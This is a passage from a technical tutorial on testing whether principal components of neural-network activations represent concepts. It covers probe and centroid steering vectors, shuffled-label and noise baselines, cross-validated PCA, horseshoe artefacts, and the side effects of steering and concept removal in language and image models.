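where m is the overall mean, c_i is the effect of colour i, and s_j is the effect of shape j. The colour effects sum to zero, so they span at most N − 1 dimensions, and so do the shape effects. The N² vectors therefore vary in at most 2N − 2 dimensions. For six colours and six shapes, that is 10 dimensions, where 36 unrelated vectors could vary in 35.

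Savietto and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 36 combinations, applied PCA to the 36 weight vectors, and projected each vector onto the first 10 components. If the errors in the weight vectors were spread evenly over all 35 dimensions, the projection would remove about 70% of their variance and keep all the colour and shape effects. It would also remove any real effect specific to one combination, such as something distinctive about red squares.

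They tested the vectors by steering. For each activation, they took the part along one combination's vector and moved it onto another's. A test succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the original, and still reported a third object correctly. They compared the probe vectors with centroids, which are the mean activations for a combination minus the overall mean:

| Vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
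|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Probe after PCA | 44% | 47% | 18% |
| Centroid | 78% | 36% | 75% |

The projection made unusable vectors partly usable, but centroids did better in two of the three models. The order was the same in a simpler test that changed the colour of objects in photographs. There, the projection improved the probe vectors from 4% to 32% in Qwen, from 61% to 92% in InternVL and from 4% to 16% in Gemma, while centroids reached 85%, 88% and 96% respectively. Part of PCA's benefit may come from removing what all the probe vectors have in common, which centroids exclude by construction.

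The similarities between the 36 vectors support the additive model. Pairs with the same colour or the same shape were more similar than pairs with neither in common, and the similarity hardly depended on which colour or shape they shared. This regularity also makes some components explain nearly equal variance, but the projection still works because it depends only on the span of the 10 components, not on what each one represents.

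## How to test whether a component represents a concept

A component that separates two classes on a plot might reflect chance, a nuisance, or several concepts at once. A researcher can check for each of these:

1. Measure how much between-class variance the component captures in new data, and compare this with shuffled labels.
2. Check that its variance exceeds what noise would produce, and that it reappears when computed from other prompts.
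3. Vary known nuisances, such as topic and length, and see whether the component responds to them.
4. Move activations along the component and measure the effect on the concept and on other properties of the output.

In an invented example, a researcher looks for politeness in a model whose activations have d = 1,000 dimensions. They write 4,000 requests, each polite or blunt, about cooking or travel, and short or long, with 500 requests for each of the eight combinations. Unknown to the researcher, length adds a variance of 12, politeness 4 and topic 3.9, along perpendicular directions, and the background variance is 1. The researcher computes the principal components from half of the requests and keeps the other half for testing.

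The results below follow from the earlier formulas for the spiked model and the assumption that sampling error has rotated PC2 and PC3 by 30° within their plane. Sampling error can cause such a rotation because politeness and topic have nearly equal variance.

### Held-out data and shuffled labels

The researcher estimates δ from the held-out requests and computes its squared cosine with each component. They then shuffle the labels many times and repeat the calculation after each shuffle.

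| Component | Eigenvalue | Between-class variance captured | Average with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 13.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| PC2 | 5.7 | 57% | 0.4% |
| PC3 | 5.5 | 19% | 0.4% |

PC2 captures far more than chance would explain, since it captures less than 1.7% in 95% of the shuffles. Its true share is about 65%, but the estimate is lower because the held-out class means are noisy.

The shuffled baseline matters most when one component has most of the variance. Shuffled labels still produce a small difference between the two class means, and this difference tends to lie along directions of high variance. Massive activations can produce a component with 97% of the variance, which would capture more than 90% of this chance difference in most shuffles.

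### Noise baselines and resampling

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with those of uncorrelated data. The usual version today is the shuffling method described earlier, which permutes each coordinate separately across the examples. In the invented data, the largest eigenvalue after shuffling is about 3.0. The first three eigenvalues before shuffling exceed this, but the fourth, at about 2.9, does not.

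Massive activations can make this baseline too high. Shuffling keeps the variance of every coordinate, so a few coordinates with huge variance also produce huge eigenvalues in the shuffled data, and real components can fall below them. It is better to remove massive activations first.

To check stability, the researcher can split the prompts into two halves, compute the components in each, and compare them. All tokens from one prompt must stay in the same half, as must prompts built from the same template or seed case, because otherwise the halves share noise. A bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, has a similar problem when n is not much larger than d. Each resample contains about 63% of the original prompts, so the components can look more stable than they would be with new data.

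In the spiked model, the two halves have independent noise, so the absolute cosine between their estimates of a component is roughly the alignment of each estimate with the true direction. Splitting the researcher's 2,000 requests into halves of 1,000 gives a cosine of 0.92 for PC1, but the cosine for PC2 might be only 0.3 because sampling error rotates PC2 differently in each half.

The plane of PC2 and PC3 is much more stable than the individual axes, as we would expect from the Davis–Kahan bound. Two planes can be compared using two angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one plane and a vector in the other, and the second is the smallest angle between vectors in the two planes that are at right angles to the first pair. In the example, both angles have cosines of about 0.75, while two random planes in 1,000 dimensions would give cosines below 0.1. The researcher should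 therefore trust the plane but not the individual axes. PC1 is the most stable component, although it only measures length.

### Varying the nuisances

Because the example crosses politeness with topic and length, the researcher can measure how much of each component's variance each factor accounts for. In the held-out requests, length accounts for 92% of the variance in PC1 scores. Politeness accounts for 58% of the variance in PC2 scores and topic for 19%.

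The next step is to write new requests that are all short and all about cooking. With 2,000 of them, politeness becomes PC1, with an alignment of 0.86. The researcher can then check whether this component also separates polite from blunt requests when the requests are about travel or are long. The researcher can also hold politeness constant. In uniformly polite requests with the original mix of topics and lengths, the variance along the old PC2 falls from 4.4 to 1.8, and topic accounts for most of the remaining variance above the background.

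These checks cover only the nuisance variables that the researcher thought of. If every polite request also contained the word "please", the component could track that word rather than politeness and still pass every check.

### Using repeats to separate signal from noise

Neuroscientists face a related problem, because a brain responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that saw 2,800 images. *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (Morales, di Santo and Muñoz, 2023) notes that about half of the variance in such activity is unrelated to the images. Ordinary PCA can't separate this variance from the variance related to the images.

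Cross-validated PCA uses two presentations of each image. Let the two centred responses be

x⁽¹⁾ = s + e⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾ = s + e⁽²⁾,

where s depends on the image and the noise terms are independent. The method computes components from the first presentations, projects both sets of responses onto them, and multiplies the two scores for each image. Along a direction v, the average product is approximately

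E[(vᵀx⁽¹⁾)(vᵀx⁽²⁾)] ≈ E[(vᵀs)²],

because the noise terms average out. Squaring the scores from a single presentation would add the noise variance.

With this method, Stringer and colleagues found that image-related variance was spread over many components, with the variance of the nth component falling as 1/n. A reanalysis, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), found that the variance falls faster than 1/n in the later components. The leading components appear to be easier to estimate than the later ones, especially in recordings with more neurons than trials.

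Most neural networks give exactly the same activation when a prompt is repeated, so cross-validated PCA would count all the variance as signal unless something differs between the repeats. Morales and colleagues added random noise to the internal units of a small artificial network, and cross-validated PCA recovered the decay of variance they had measured without noise. This confirms that the method works, but interpretability researchers are concerned about nuisance variation other than added noise.

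Paraphrases are probably a better substitute. Suppose the researcher pairs each request with a paraphrase that has the same topic and politeness but a randomly chosen length. If the background noise is independent, the average product of the paired scores is zero on PC1, even though PC1 has the most variance. On PC2 it is 3.4, out of a variance of 4.4. This method identifies length as a nuisance but still counts topic as signal.

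The two members of a pair can also share only politeness, such as a polite request about soup and a polite request about trains. The average product is then the between-class variance along the component, which equals b times the component's alignment with δ. For PC2, this is 2.6.

Anything the repeats share by accident also counts as signal. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) makes this point about brain recordings, where slow drift can affect both presentations of a stimulus. Paraphrases from one language model might similarly share its style.

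### Waves and horseshoes

Some data produce orderly components without a concept behind each one. Suppose that activations drift through a text, with each token adding a small random step in a new direction. If the text is long and d is large, the scores on successive components approach cosine waves,

cos(πt), cos(2πt), cos(3πt), …,

where t runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. PC1 holds about 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%.

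When PC1 follows cos(πt) and PC2 follows cos(2πt), where t runs from 0 to 1 through the text, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, often called a horseshoe, because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1. An analyst might conclude that PC1 tracks progress through the text and that PC2 contrasts its middle with its ends, even though the pattern arises only because neighbouring activations are similar.

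Parallel analysis doesn't detect when a random walk in the activations produces wave-shaped components, because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring activations and the real eigenvalues then far exceed the baseline. Simulated random walks make a better baseline. Testing the components on a second text also reveals the problem. PCA on the second text gives scores with the same wave shapes, but its activations moved in other directions, so the first text's components capture almost none of its variance.

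A real ordered quantity, such as date or size, can produce a horseshoe whose directions reappear in new data, as the circle radii did in the small transformer. PC1 and PC2 then both reflect that one quantity. Their scores are uncorrelated, but a quadratic function of PC1 predicts PC2 almost perfectly, which is easy to check.

Differences in timing have a similar effect. If the same response f(t) occurs slightly later in some units of a network, by an amount s, then

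f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s f′(t) + (s²/2) f″(t).

PCA can return separate components for a response and its derivatives. In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) saw components that resembled each other's derivatives in recordings from monkeys making decisions. They attributed these components to small timing differences between neurons. The components appeared even though the method used labels to separate decisions from stimuli.

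### Searching through many plots

An analyst who plots every pair of the first ten components in each layer of a 32-layer model gets 1,440 plots. With few prompts, some of these plots can separate the classes by chance.

Suppose an analyst labels 15 prompts by coin toss. A straight line can perfectly separate 212 of the 32,768 possible labellings of 15 points in a plane, or 0.65%, although some of these put nearly all the points in one class. An analyst who looks at all 1,440 plots should expect about nine with perfect separation. With 20 prompts, the expected number is 0.5. It grows if the analyst also accepts plots with an error or two, or tries several concepts. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so the plots that separate the labels by chance come in groups, but their expected number stays the same.

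With hundreds of independent prompts, a component is very unlikely to separate concepts perfectly by luck. But an analyst who sees clear clusters can still look for a label that fits them, and often one of the many possible labels will.

The simplest protection against a chance separation is to choose the layer, components and concept on one set of prompts and test that single choice on another. If there are too few prompts to split, the analyst can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times, recording the best separation from each search. The real result has to exceed these best separations, because comparing it with an average shuffled plot would not account for the analyst having picked the best of many plots.

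### Intervening along the component

Finally, the researcher adds each candidate direction to the activations and measures several properties of the output. In the invented example, suppose that one unit along the politeness direction raises the log-odds of a polite reply by 0.5, and one unit along the topic direction does the same for a reply about cooking. Adding vectors of length 4 then gives:

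| Direction | Change for politeness | Change for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| PC2 of the original requests | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| PC1 with topic and length fixed | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Difference of means | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Random direction | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

PC2 passed the test with shuffled labels and strongly affects politeness, so a researcher who measured only politeness would probably conclude that PC2 represents it. But PC2 also affects cooking, which shows that it mixes the two concepts.

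Changing the activations along a random direction shows how much any change of the same size affects the output. This control needs several random directions because their effects vary. Activations also usually vary much less along a random direction than along a leading component, so other components with similar eigenvalues are useful additional controls. The difference between the class means shows how much effect a direction chosen with labels has, but it is a good standard only if nuisance variables are balanced across the classes. Testing several strengths also helps, because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a network.

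### Does separation predict selective effects?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used SAEs and supervised probes, rather than PCA, to test whether directions that separate concepts also control them separately. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could vary how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

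The SAEs did well on correlational measures. Most features predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over several features. A classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues then took the most correlated feature and set it to five times its maximum activation. They used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure the resulting change in log-odds for every concept value. Selectivity is the change for the target divided by the summed changes for all values of the other three concepts, ignoring signs. In the invented example, PC2's selectivity would be 1.6/0.9, or about 1.8.

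Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and the correlation between concepts. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so a feature that changed them all equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The features favoured their targets, but at a selectivity of 0.29, which was common, unrelated values change on average 40% to 50% as much as the target. The best individual features scored up to 1.29.

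The correlational scores had been high for every kind of SAE, so they were little help in predicting these side effects. The side effects came from individual features rather than from interactions between them. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Principal components could have similar side effects, because later layers can use two directions for the same output even if those directions are at right angles in an earlier layer.

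The experiment used a narrow set of sentences, and a setting of five times the maximum activation may exaggerate side effects. It also measured these effects with classifiers rather than in generated text. Still, it is good evidence that a direction that detects one concept may also change others.

### Side effects in image models

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, measured side effects in image models and did include PCA. They removed a concept direction v from each activation h by computing h − (vᵀh)v. Their measure of collateral damage is the resulting loss of accuracy on images that lack the concept, where an ideal removal would change nothing. The results for one model, DINOv2, include 39 facial attributes, with the person's sex as the classification task, and four kinds of artefact in photographs of skin lesions:

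| Direction | Faces: detection (AUROC) | Faces: damage (points) | Skin: detection (AUROC) | Skin: damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 6.1 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.86 | 9.0 |
| PC1 of all activations | 0.68 | 8.3 | 0.68 | 12.9 |
| PC1 of differences | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.63 | 10.0 |

AurA weights each coordinate by how well it detects the concept on its own. On faces, it detected attributes exactly as well as difference of means but caused about one twenty-fifth as much damage, so detection accuracy is a poor guide to side effects. The skin results are less certain because they cover only four concepts.

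Difference of means probably did so much damage because many facial attributes, such as baldness, are more common in one sex. The difference vector for baldness therefore contains part of the direction for sex, and removing it harms the task. Consistent with this, the difference vector for a typical attribute had a cosine of 0.82 with the difference vector for some other attribute, compared with 0.17 for vectors from the support vector machine.

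A direction can also detect a concept poorly and still be useful for intervening on it. Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks to images and computed PC1 of the differences in activations between matched images with and without them. In one test on another model, SigLIP, this direction detected the watermark much less well than difference of means, with F1 scores (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.51 and 0.88. Yet removing the PC1 direction undid 96% of the watermark's effect on accuracy, compared with 89% for difference of means. Removing PC1 of all the activations made accuracy worse than leaving the watermark in place.
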